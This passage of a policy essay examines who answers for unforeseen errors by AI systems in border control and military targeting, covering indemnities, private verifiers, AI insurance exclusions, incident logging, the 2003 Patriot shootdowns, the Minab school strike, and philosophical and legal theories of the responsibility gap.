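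A contractor loses the indemnity if its "principal officials" caused the loss through wilful misconduct or a lack of good faith. The clause, *52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), defines these officials as directors, managers and others who run all or most of the business, a whole plant or a major operation. An engineer who carelessly skipped a test would not usually count as one.

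The government has good reason to indemnify contractors, because insurers may be unwilling to cover the work and a firm that might lose everything will not bid. But if the government pays the damages whether or not a contractor tested its system, testing saves the contractor no money, even under strict liability.

A badly worded indemnity could discourage testing. If an agency promised to cover "unforeseen behaviour of the targeting model", taxpayers would pay for errors the contractor had not forecast, and the contractor would pay for the rest. Testing would then increase the contractor's share by helping it forecast more errors. It would be better to cover only errors within a written forecast that the agency has accepted, and to make the indemnity conditional on agreed tests.

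US rules already somewhat favour the SAFETY Act, the scheme with a test. Before granting an indemnity for a technology that DHS could designate under the Act, an agency generally has to ask DHS whether that protection would be appropriate and get approval from the White House budget office. The defence secretary can bypass this step for military or intelligence activities, where an unpredictable system may do the most damage. The August 2025 rewrite of the purchasing rules, set out in Schwabe's *FAR Part 50* (2025), still covers both schemes.

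### Private verifiers

DHS does its own reviews, but a government could also license private companies to do them. Hadfield and Clark call this a regulatory market. Elected governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate. Private regulators devise ways of achieving them and apply for a licence. Each AI company must buy the services of one licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and those whose clients miss the government's targets can lose their licences.

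Hadfield and Clark mainly want to attract money and engineers to the business of regulating AI, which they think governments can't do well alone. In one of their examples, a private regulator of drones with facial recognition audits accuracy across demographic groups and collects complaints about the drones' behaviour. A government could also make predictability one of its targets by requiring that approved systems' errors stay close to the errors forecast for them. One regulator might check this with an assessor model and another with live trials.

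Their proposal makes the service compulsory and does not depend on limiting liability. California's SB 813 originally made it voluntary and offered a legal benefit instead. In the early version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certifier had approved a model at the time of an injury, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, though the claimant could have tried to prove otherwise.

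The governor signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The text at GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has no presumption. A state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. If a developer has passed an audit under a recognised standard, this is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Passing an audit may therefore help a careful firm persuade a jury, but the firm could still lose.

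Other states are considering the idea. Fathom, a group that backed the California bill, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that it expected similar bills elsewhere. Legislators in Minnesota and Ohio have introduced bills to license verifiers. The Virginia General Assembly passed *Chapter 426*, which orders a study of the subject, with a report due on 1 November 2026. None of these measures requires a federal agency to buy only verified systems, but a defence contractor could use a state-recognised audit as evidence in a lawsuit or a bid.

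### Lenient verifiers and outdated approvals

Critics of the original California bill worried that a shield would remove a company's main reason to make its product safe, as the newsletter Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* argued. Whether it does depends on what the verifier requires. Suppose a complete shield is available to the border contractor, which would otherwise be strictly liable. If the verifier requires the £1.5 million of tests, the contractor will pay for them, because it would owe £4 million in damages if it did nothing and will owe none with the shield. The tests will spare 200 people a year from wrongful detention. If a rival verifier approves the system after £200,000 of paperwork, the contractor will choose that verifier instead, and all 400 wrongful detentions a year will continue.

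Verifiers that depend on developers for business have an incentive to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They reply that a government would have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that competitors would have a reason to expose a regulator that cheats. The government would still need its own experts and would have to be willing to revoke licences. California's law prohibits fees that depend on a verifier's findings, but a verifier known for failing the developers it assesses may still lose future work.

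An agency could reduce the temptation by choosing the verifier itself. It could also have verifiers forecast the errors of each system they approve, and publish their Brier scores. A lenient verifier would have to either predict many errors, which would embarrass its client, or predict few and get a bad score. Scoring works poorly for classified systems, whose results nobody can publish, and for systems that rarely fail. Defence may also have too few suppliers to support several verifiers. Hadfield and Clark say a competitive market would be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular type of AI.

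An approval can also remain in force after the approved system has changed. A SAFETY Act award typically lasts five years, during which a supplier may replace its model many times. Under the early California bill, the question was whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened, which would not have helped a claimant much if the tests concerned an older version. The approval could lapse after a major change, as with a certificate for a human-machine team. The SAFETY Act kit has a form for notifying DHS of modifications, and the Ohio bill would make verifiers monitor models continuously. However, if every small update required a full review, suppliers might delay security fixes. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after each update and require a full review only if the results fall outside the forecast.

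### How an insurer could charge for unpredictability

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to find problems that a verifier might prefer to overlook. It can also charge more to cover a system whose losses are unpredictable, even if they are no higher on average.

Suppose two contractors each cause an average of £2 million of insured harm a year. One causes between £1.8 million and £2.2 million every year, while the other causes £1 million in nine years out of ten and £11 million in the tenth. To be sure of paying every claim, the insurer must hold £0.2 million above the average for the steady contractor and £9 million for the erratic one. If holding that money costs 10% a year, the premiums before other expenses are £2.02 million and £2.9 million. The erratic contractor would pay an extra £880,000 a year for being unpredictable, and could save most of it by finding out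 what goes wrong in the tenth year.

Tests that halve the border contractor's wrongful detentions should cut its premium from about £4 million to £2 million, saving more than the tests cost. But if the insurer can't tell whether the contractor tested, it will charge the same either way. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research group, lists terms that insurers may use to deal with this problem, including mandatory audits of models, outside certification, reporting duties and limits on use. An audit could include a predictability assessment.

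Deductibles, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, also preserve some incentive. In this example, with a deductible of £1,000 per detention, preventing 200 detentions saves the contractor only £200,000. For the saving to cover the cost of the tests, the deductible would have to reach £7,500 of each £10,000 claim, which would leave the contractor with little insurance. Audited discounts on premiums therefore look more promising.

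### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers have recently moved towards refusing to cover AI risks rather than pricing them. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. Berkley's exclusion applies to any kind of AI, in policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans.

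Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, has published three optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. Two of them matter directly to the wrongly detained traveller, because they remove cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, and the standard American general liability policy counts false arrest and detention as such an injury. Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A language model that writes a note recommending detention clearly qualifies. An insurer might argue that a simpler program that only flags a passport number also creates a response, but the contractor would dispute that.

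Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use this wording. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin expected insurers to quickly add some form of AI exclusion to most types of policy, but said some might prefer to charge extra for the risk. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, argued that without them underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all.

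Some companies sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, including against the gradual decline that occurs when real-world data drift away from the training data. Armilla launched a liability policy backed by Lloyd's of London in April 2025. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some types of risk and exclude others, while older policies that don't mention AI leave cover for many uncertain. The study relied on insurers' public statements, so it does not establish which claims they would pay.

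Policies that cover declining performance come closest to insuring against unpredictability, because the insurer has to agree beforehand on how well the model should work. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, argues that insurers should encourage good risk management instead of excluding AI. An exclusion treats contractors the same whether or not they tested their systems, although it leaves them to pay for their own errors if they can.

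### Why defence and intelligence are harder to insure

Insurers use past claims to set premiums, and they have few for AI. If ten similar systems have each run for a year without a severe failure, the true chance of one could still be as high as about one in four a year for each system. If a failure would cost £20 million, the premium would have to cover an average loss of anywhere from almost nothing to about £5 million a year. The Geneva Association considers narrow systems that classify or predict easier to insure than generative AI, so the border contractor may find cover more easily than an intelligence service that uses a language model.

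Contractors that share a model are also harder to insure. An insurer with 100 erratic contractors like the one above would normally expect about ten of them to have a bad year, and would pay roughly £200 million in total. If all 100 had built their products on the same model and it failed everywhere at once, the insurer would pay £1.1 billion. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the clearest new limit on what private insurers can cover. Governments that want every agency to adopt the same few leading models make the concentration worse.

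War is mostly uninsurable for similar reasons, since it can cause enormous losses to many policyholders at once. The standard American liability policy excludes harm from war, including undeclared war and warlike action by a military force. The maker of targeting software may therefore have no cover for the deaths its product is most likely to cause, and no insurer with a reason to inspect it. What a war exclusion covers can be unclear. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that an older exclusion did not let insurers reject the drug company Merck's claim over NotPetya, a cyberattack that the US government had blamed on Russia. Insurers have since tightened their wording, so a contractor can't count on the same result.

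Secrecy prevents an insurer from checking the system, investigating a claim, or learning about past failures, which it needs to know to set prices. An auditor with security clearance could examine the system and give the insurer only a grade, but the insurer would have to trust that grade without being able to check it. Agencies themselves mostly don't pay premiums, because governments usually bear their own losses instead of buying insurance. A finance ministry could imitate a premium by charging each agency's budget according to its forecast errors and past payouts, if the ministry had reliable records of both.

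## Records, incident reports and investigations

A finance ministry that wanted to charge agencies for their errors would need to know what went wrong and how often, as would an insurer, a judge, or an engineer trying to prevent a repeat. Most of them become involved after the decision, so they depend on what the software and its users recorded at the time and on whether anyone reported the error.

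### What an investigator needs to know

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its systems should be traceable. It can be difficult to turn such principles into concrete actions, as Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) warn in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommended practices for US national security agencies. For traceability, the main action is to keep a log of each decision:

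| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The model's version, settings, instructions and filters | The supplier or the agency may have changed them since |
| The inputs, with the date of each database entry | The model may have worked correctly on old information |
| The output and its stated confidence | A rerun may give a different answer |
| What the operator saw | The screen may have left out the model's doubts |
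| How long the operator had | A few seconds may be too short for a real check |
| What the operator did, and what happened next | The harm may have come from a later step |

Suppose the log for the wrongly detained nurse contains only the software's referral and the officer's decision to detain her. That record would suggest that a careless officer trusted a bad recommendation. A fuller log might show that the software gave the referral a 54% chance of being right, that the screen displayed only a red banner, and that the officer had 40 seconds to decide because a dozen other travellers were waiting. The agency would then have good reason to change the screen and the staffing, since punishing the officer would not fix those problems.

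Records have to include the times of individual decisions. US Central Command averaged one target every 86 seconds on the first day of the Iran campaign, but investigators can't tell from that average how long a person spent checking a particular target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the system recorded when each recommendation appeared and when someone approved it, investigators could at least identify approvals that were too fast to have involved a check.

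A log cannot show whether the officer read the screen, so investigators have to ask him. They also cannot safely rely on a language model's explanation of its answer, because the explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached that answer. The unit under investigation should not hold the only copy of the log.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An investigator who has the inputs may run the model again and get a different answer, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Many language models choose each word partly at random. The supplier may also have replaced the model, or someone may have updated a database that it searches. If the output came at the end of a long exchange, the investigator would have to restore everything earlier in that exchange, because the output depended on it.

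Switching off a model's randomness doesn't always make its answers repeatable, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A busy server may group requests differently from one moment to the next, which can change the order of such sums, and a tiny difference is sometimes enough to make the model pick another word. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers.

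An agency therefore has to save the original output. Reruns can still show how typical it was. If the model refers the nurse in 97 runs out of 100, it will probably refer other nurses like her. If it refers her in only three, the investigator should test a larger sample of commuters before concluding that the software treats them badly as a group. The investigator should also look harder at why the officer accepted an unusual output.

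### From the first report to a correction

The night of the earthquake, when the system referred hundreds of relief workers, is a useful test of how an agency would handle an incident. The software would raise no alarm, so the agency would first have to detect the problem itself, which it could do by comparing the number of referrals with its forecast. It expects 10,000 referrals a year, or about 27 a day, and if the number varied only by chance, it would exceed 43 on less than one day a year. Several hundred in one evening would stand out immediately. Daily counts would not reveal a single error, such as the wrongful detention of one nurse, so the agency also needs travellers' complaints and random checks.

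Anyone who notices a problem should be able to report it without first proving that the software caused it. The report should go to the contractor and to an official outside the unit, in case the unit's supervisor does not want to count it.

Fixing the software straight away can destroy the evidence, so engineers should first copy the model, its settings and the logs. If the system is still doing harm, the agency can switch it off in the meantime.

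To find the cause, investigators can change one thing at a time. They might rerun the relief workers' bookings with a different destination, then show the original referrals to officers who have more time and count how many people those officers would still detain. They should also check whether the agency had forecast this kind of error. If it had, and accepted the risk, investigators need to ask whether it accepted too much risk. If a simulated disaster would have revealed the error, the agency needs better tests.

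The contractor then changes the software, and the agency adds the earthquake to its test cases and checks that the change has not caused new errors. Other agencies that use the same model should get the test case too. This last step is easy to neglect, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency did with its damage-assessment software. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government set up a mechanism to review AI incidents and learn from them. It expects AI companies to share too little voluntarily as they come to have more to lose from transparency.

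### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three crew members. Patriot used conventional software rather than machine learning, but investigators had to work out, as they would with a machine learning system, how the automated system and its operators' actions had combined to cause the shootdowns.

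The US Army shared some lessons before anyone had settled the causes. By July 2003 it had prepared a briefing on friendly fire, including the Patriot incidents, so that units could learn from it quickly while the Army and US Central Command kept investigating (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). This seems sensible, because a unit in the field needs to know that its equipment may mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, even if nobody can yet explain why.

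The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the defence secretary, published a short summary in January 2005 and kept its full report classified. Its task force found that Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. It described "a complex chain of events and failures", and said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. It did identify three shortcomings:

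- The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
- Air defence systems did not share information well, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

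The third point is often the one people remember. The designers automated the system because they had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which people may be too slow to respond. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If each flight had passed each of the 60 Patriot units once, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and an error rate of one in a million would be expected to produce two or three mistakes. A test against incoming missiles would have revealed very little about this risk.

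The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It did not blame the automation alone, and it judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. More human control might lead to more deaths in the heavy attacks the system was built for, so the right amount depends on the conditions a unit expects. The failure to correct the poor performance seen in exercises is harder to excuse, because somebody had detected the problem and reported it.

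### Who has to report an AI incident

After the Patriot shootdowns, the victims' own armed forces wanted to know what had happened. A wrongly detained foreigner can't count on an institution taking the same interest in her case, so whether anyone investigates it may depend on a legal duty to report it.

The European Union has the most detailed reporting duty. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful detention could qualify even if nobody was hurt. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. However, these duties are subject to the same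 delay and national security exemption as the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The exemption refers to AI systems rather than models, so this duty may still apply when a security service builds a system on such a model. But a developer that cannot see how the service uses its model will rarely learn of incidents it should report.

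The United Kingdom appears to have no general duty to report AI incidents. Organisations must tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours about a personal data breach that puts people at risk. A breach is a security failure that leads to data being lost, altered or disclosed, so a wrong referral based on secure data does not count. Agencies with surveillance powers must report certain errors to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees their use of those powers. This duty covers failures to follow surveillance law, so it probably does not cover a model's incorrect analysis of lawfully intercepted messages.

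In the United States, the duty to report an error depends mostly on the kind of harm it causes. The armed forces must report accidents that kill or injure people or do costly damage, and they have separate rules for investigating friendly fire. Intelligence agencies must inform the congressional intelligence committees of significant intelligence failures. Officials could follow all these rules without learning how many of the errors involved AI. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

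NSPM-11 does not fill this gap by itself. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term in any of its orders, so agencies have no instruction to carry it out. The governance policy it orders must include "implementation and reporting requirements". A duty to report incidents would have to come from that policy, the classified annex or an agency's own rules. If officials copied the memorandum's definition into a new duty, the duty would still not cover the case of the relief workers, because the definition covers only degraded performance and data loss.

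### Separate inquiries for safety and blame

A legal duty to report an accident can't make the people involved say everything they know. Military aviation deals with this by holding two inquiries after a serious accident. In the US Air Force, a safety board first looks for the cause to prevent another accident. It can promise confidentiality to witnesses and to the companies that made the equipment, and the Air Force may not use their confidential statements to discipline anyone. An accident board then investigates separately and writes a report that families, courts and the public can read. It receives the factual evidence, such as flight data and photographs of the wreckage, but not the confidential statements or the safety board's analysis.

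American courts have protected this arrangement. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), an Air Force pilot had sued a company over injuries he suffered when he ejected from his aircraft. The company sought the confidential statements that the pilot and another airman had given to safety investigators. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Air Force could withhold them. Losing the case would have given airmen a reason to hide their mistakes from future safety investigators.

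The case for doing the same with AI is fairly strong. An officer who approved 50 referrals without reading them can best explain why the screen made that so easy, but he is unlikely to volunteer this if he expects to lose his job. An engineer may know which tests the contractor skipped. The findings are also more useful than those about a single aircraft, because many agencies may be running the same model.

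But the split works in aviation partly because crashes are public knowledge. If an agency can keep an AI error secret, the confidential inquiry may be the only one, and nobody would be held accountable for the error. Most of the evidence about an AI error is in logs, and a contractor could try to hide them by giving them to the safety board and calling them confidential. Both inquiries should therefore receive the logs, as they do flight data, and only the statements and the board's analysis should stay confidential. An agency that wrongly detains 400 people a year cannot hold two full inquiries into each case. It might hold them for deaths, serious injuries and clusters of similar errors, and review a random sample of the rest.

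Confidentiality should not protect anyone who deleted a log or deliberately ignored a warning. The second inquiry should decide how far individuals are accountable for lesser failings.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is no final death count. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

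US officials have said little on the record about who was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. President Trump told reporters in late June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States had done it (Associated Press, 2026). The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The US government rejected the findings, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

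Unnamed officials have described the military's own inquiries in more detail. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial investigation had found by early March that US forces were likely responsible for the strike. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, published by Oman Observer, cites people briefed on the preliminary findings. They said Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, but they could not yet say why nobody had double-checked the data.

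No published official finding establishes whether AI played a part in the Minab strike. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (Ardent, 2026) summarises what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg. They said that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that the Maven software then included it among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and cannot correct outdated entries in the military's intelligence databases.

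If the unnamed sources are right, the original error was in a database and the software passed it on. The model could then have worked as intended. To find out how much difference the software made, investigators would need to know what the analysts saw, whether the screen showed the age of the entry, and how long each person spent reviewing the site. They would also need to know whether officers without the software would have checked more carefully.

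The military made corrections before publication. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, have made dozens of changes to it. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Commanders have also strengthened the procedures for reviewing targets before a strike. These changes suggest that officials saw a need for better checks, but they do not prove that the software caused the error, because an organisation may add a safeguard that would have helped even if its absence was not the main cause.

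Publication has been much slower. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to an official quoted by KEYT, a California television station. The official said the delay since then was because the findings needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may be a good reason, since a complicated error takes longer to explain. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, a delay that would have nothing to do with finding the cause. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

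Senators had already tried in June to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Other armed forces that use similar software cannot learn much from an unpublished report, and the families cannot use it to seek an explanation or compensation.

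### Secrecy, candour and how to protect both

Officials who resist wider reporting have some good arguments. A list of the conditions in which a targeting system fails would help an enemy, and even a count of incidents could reveal where an agency uses AI. Staff may also write less honest reports if they expect them to appear in a newspaper or in court. An agency that demanded complete openness could end up with many reports that contain nothing important.

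Giving different readers different amounts of detail would solve much of the problem with secrecy. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot report and kept the full report classified. An agency could publish the number of incidents each year and their general causes, while cleared investigators and legislators see the logs. Engineers could also give other users of the same model an artificial test case that reproduces the fault without revealing the mission. A foreign ministry, for example, could learn that the model treats old database entries as current without learning which building an air force was looking at.

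Civil aviation has a reporting system that protects candour. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A version for national security AI would need to send reports to a body with security clearances and no stake in the AI system's success, which excludes the unit that uses the system and the contractor that sells it.

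Agencies also need to avoid punishing units for reporting a lot. Suppose random checks find ten errors in one unit, whose staff had already reported eight of them, and four in another, whose staff had reported none. The first unit has more errors, but its managers already knew about most of them. If the agency treated fewer reports as better, it would rank the second unit higher. A better measure of reporting is the share of errors that staff disclosed before the checks found them, with the errors themselves judged separately.

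Secrecy should also have a time limit that the people under investigation do not control. A rule might require a public summary within six months, and let an independent official extend the deadline if publication would endanger an operation or the inquiry needs more time. A minister could ask the official for a delay on those grounds, but not because an election is approaching.

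## Who answers for an outcome nobody foresaw

An investigation into the night of the earthquake could establish exactly why the software referred hundreds of relief workers and still find that nobody broke a rule. The contractor ran the agreed tests, the agency approved the results and the officers followed their instructions. Anyone who spent that night in a cell would still want to know who answers for it. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in cases like this. Often nobody is criminally liable either, because criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, but a state can be responsible without one.

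### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for an ordinary machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

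Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly be blamed. He thought a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

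The argument they share runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over some of the things AI systems do.
3. An AI system can't be responsible itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

Few people dispute that the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Sparrow argued that it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer, and no court treats today's software as a defendant.

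The requirement of control and foresight is harder to defend. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control over the car when it hits a cyclist, and he never foresaw the cyclist. People still blame him because he kept driving when he knew he was tired. Blame can therefore rest on general foresight and on control the person had earlier. It may be enough that the border agency could foresee innocent people sometimes behaving like smugglers, even if it did not foresee an earthquake.

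"Responsible" also has several meanings. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish blame from duties to explain oneself and to prevent harm. Of these, blame depends most on foresight. If a dog that has always been gentle bites a neighbour, its owner may not deserve blame, but still owes the neighbour an apology and probably the doctor's bill. Similarly, the agency can owe the relief workers an explanation even if no official deserves punishment.

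### Choosing to use an unpredictable system

Officials have some control over an AI system's errors because they decide whether to launch it. If three of the agency's last ten systems made errors in groups that nobody had considered, the officials who approved the eleventh knew they were taking a risk of that kind. They can answer for that decision even though they could not foresee its result. Many supposed gaps in accountability are therefore not real, including all those where someone skipped a test worth running.

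An unforeseen outcome may be nobody's fault, because the decision to use the system may have been a good one. Suppose one agency runs every reasonable test on its system and another runs none, and both then refer the same relief workers on the same night. Both agencies must answer for their decision, but only the second did anything wrong. The relief workers referred by the first agency are rather like people hurt by the earthquake itself, except that officials chose to run this risk for the public's benefit. That is a reason to compensate them even though nobody is to blame.

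The decision may also be spread among so many people that each can truthfully say it was not theirs. For example, an engineer might choose the training data, a buyer write the contract, and a minister push for quick deployment. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980.

In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that people take on responsibility in advance. They accept that unpredictability breaks the usual connection between what a person intends and what a weapon does. But they argue that someone who designs or deploys the weapon can make a "moral gambit", going ahead without knowing all the effects, hoping that nothing unwanted will happen, and agreeing to be held responsible if it does. They think this is permissible for non-lethal autonomous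 weapons but not for lethal ones.

Their idea resembles guaranteeing a friend's loan, where the guarantor owes money they never spent. But a guarantor knows the most they might owe, while an official who accepts responsibility for unforeseen outcomes has no such limit in view. A junior officer may also sign because refusing would end their career, which makes the acceptance less fair. Accepting responsibility also means little if the person who signed faces no consequences. Limiting the idea to non-lethal weapons is difficult too, because a system that only jams radios can cut off an ambulance, and somebody has to decide whether that use is still non-lethal.

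Even so, a signature given freely by a senior person with the power to refuse would deal with the problem of many hands better than an inquiry that looks for a culprit afterwards. It would work better still if the signed document included the forecast, so everyone could see which risks the person knew about.

### War crimes and the guilty mind

Most crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, require intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read this as virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is generally not enough. In 2003, however, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The defendant was Stanislav Galić, who commanded troops besieging Sarajevo.

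Suppose a drone mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier in one strike out of 50, and its commander has read a forecast of that error rate. If he orders one strike and it hits an ambulance, he took a 2% risk, which is far from virtual certainty. A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient would ask whether the risk was justified. If he orders 200 strikes, the chance that at least one hits an ambulance is about 98%, although the risk in each strike is still 2%. No international court appears to have decided whether near certainty across a campaign would count. He could also argue that he meant to hit troop carriers each time, and a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means he lacked the required intent.

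When a commander is judged by what he knew, he is safer if he has not read the forecast. This gives him a bad incentive to leave it unread, like the contractor that avoids testing because the results could be used against it.

Mistaken attacks rarely lead to war crimes trials even when no AI is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The gunship's targeting system had directed the crew to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description of their target and chose the hospital. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and the general who presented the findings said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

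A commander can also be guilty of crimes he did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander answers for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior, such as the head of an intelligence agency, is liable only if he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

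The "should have known" rule is of limited use for unpredictable AI because it applies only when a person in the commander's forces has committed a crime. If a drone hits an ambulance and nobody intended that, there is usually no crime for the commander to have prevented. The rule becomes relevant if operators learn that the software keeps marking ambulances as targets and go on approving the strikes anyway. Incident reports would then be important evidence of what their commander should have known.

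National military law can punish some conduct that falls short of a war crime. An American officer who negligently fails to do his duty can be guilty of dereliction. A commander who used a drone in conditions its approval did not cover might therefore face a charge even if he meant no harm, though his own armed forces would decide whether to bring it.

### What a state has to answer for

A state can generally be held responsible without proof that anyone intended harm or was careless, so it gains nothing by dividing a decision among many officials. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out two conditions for responsibility: the conduct must count as the state's own, and it must breach an international obligation. The acts of soldiers and officials count as the state's even when those people exceed their orders. The decision to use a piece of software counts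 as the state's act, though a contractor's coding mistake in it may not.

Personal fault can still matter indirectly, because many obligations in war are obligations to take care. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If a commander did that and the software still led him to strike an ambulance, his state may not have breached any obligation. The relief workers may have a better case than the ambulance crew, since detaining people without a proper legal basis breaches human rights law even if every official acted in good faith.

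### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, wants states to pay in more of these cases. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she noted that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed making states liable for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war that their weapons cause, without proof of a crime. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the proposal to civilian harm caused by any weapon, whether or not the act was lawful.

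Space law provides a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

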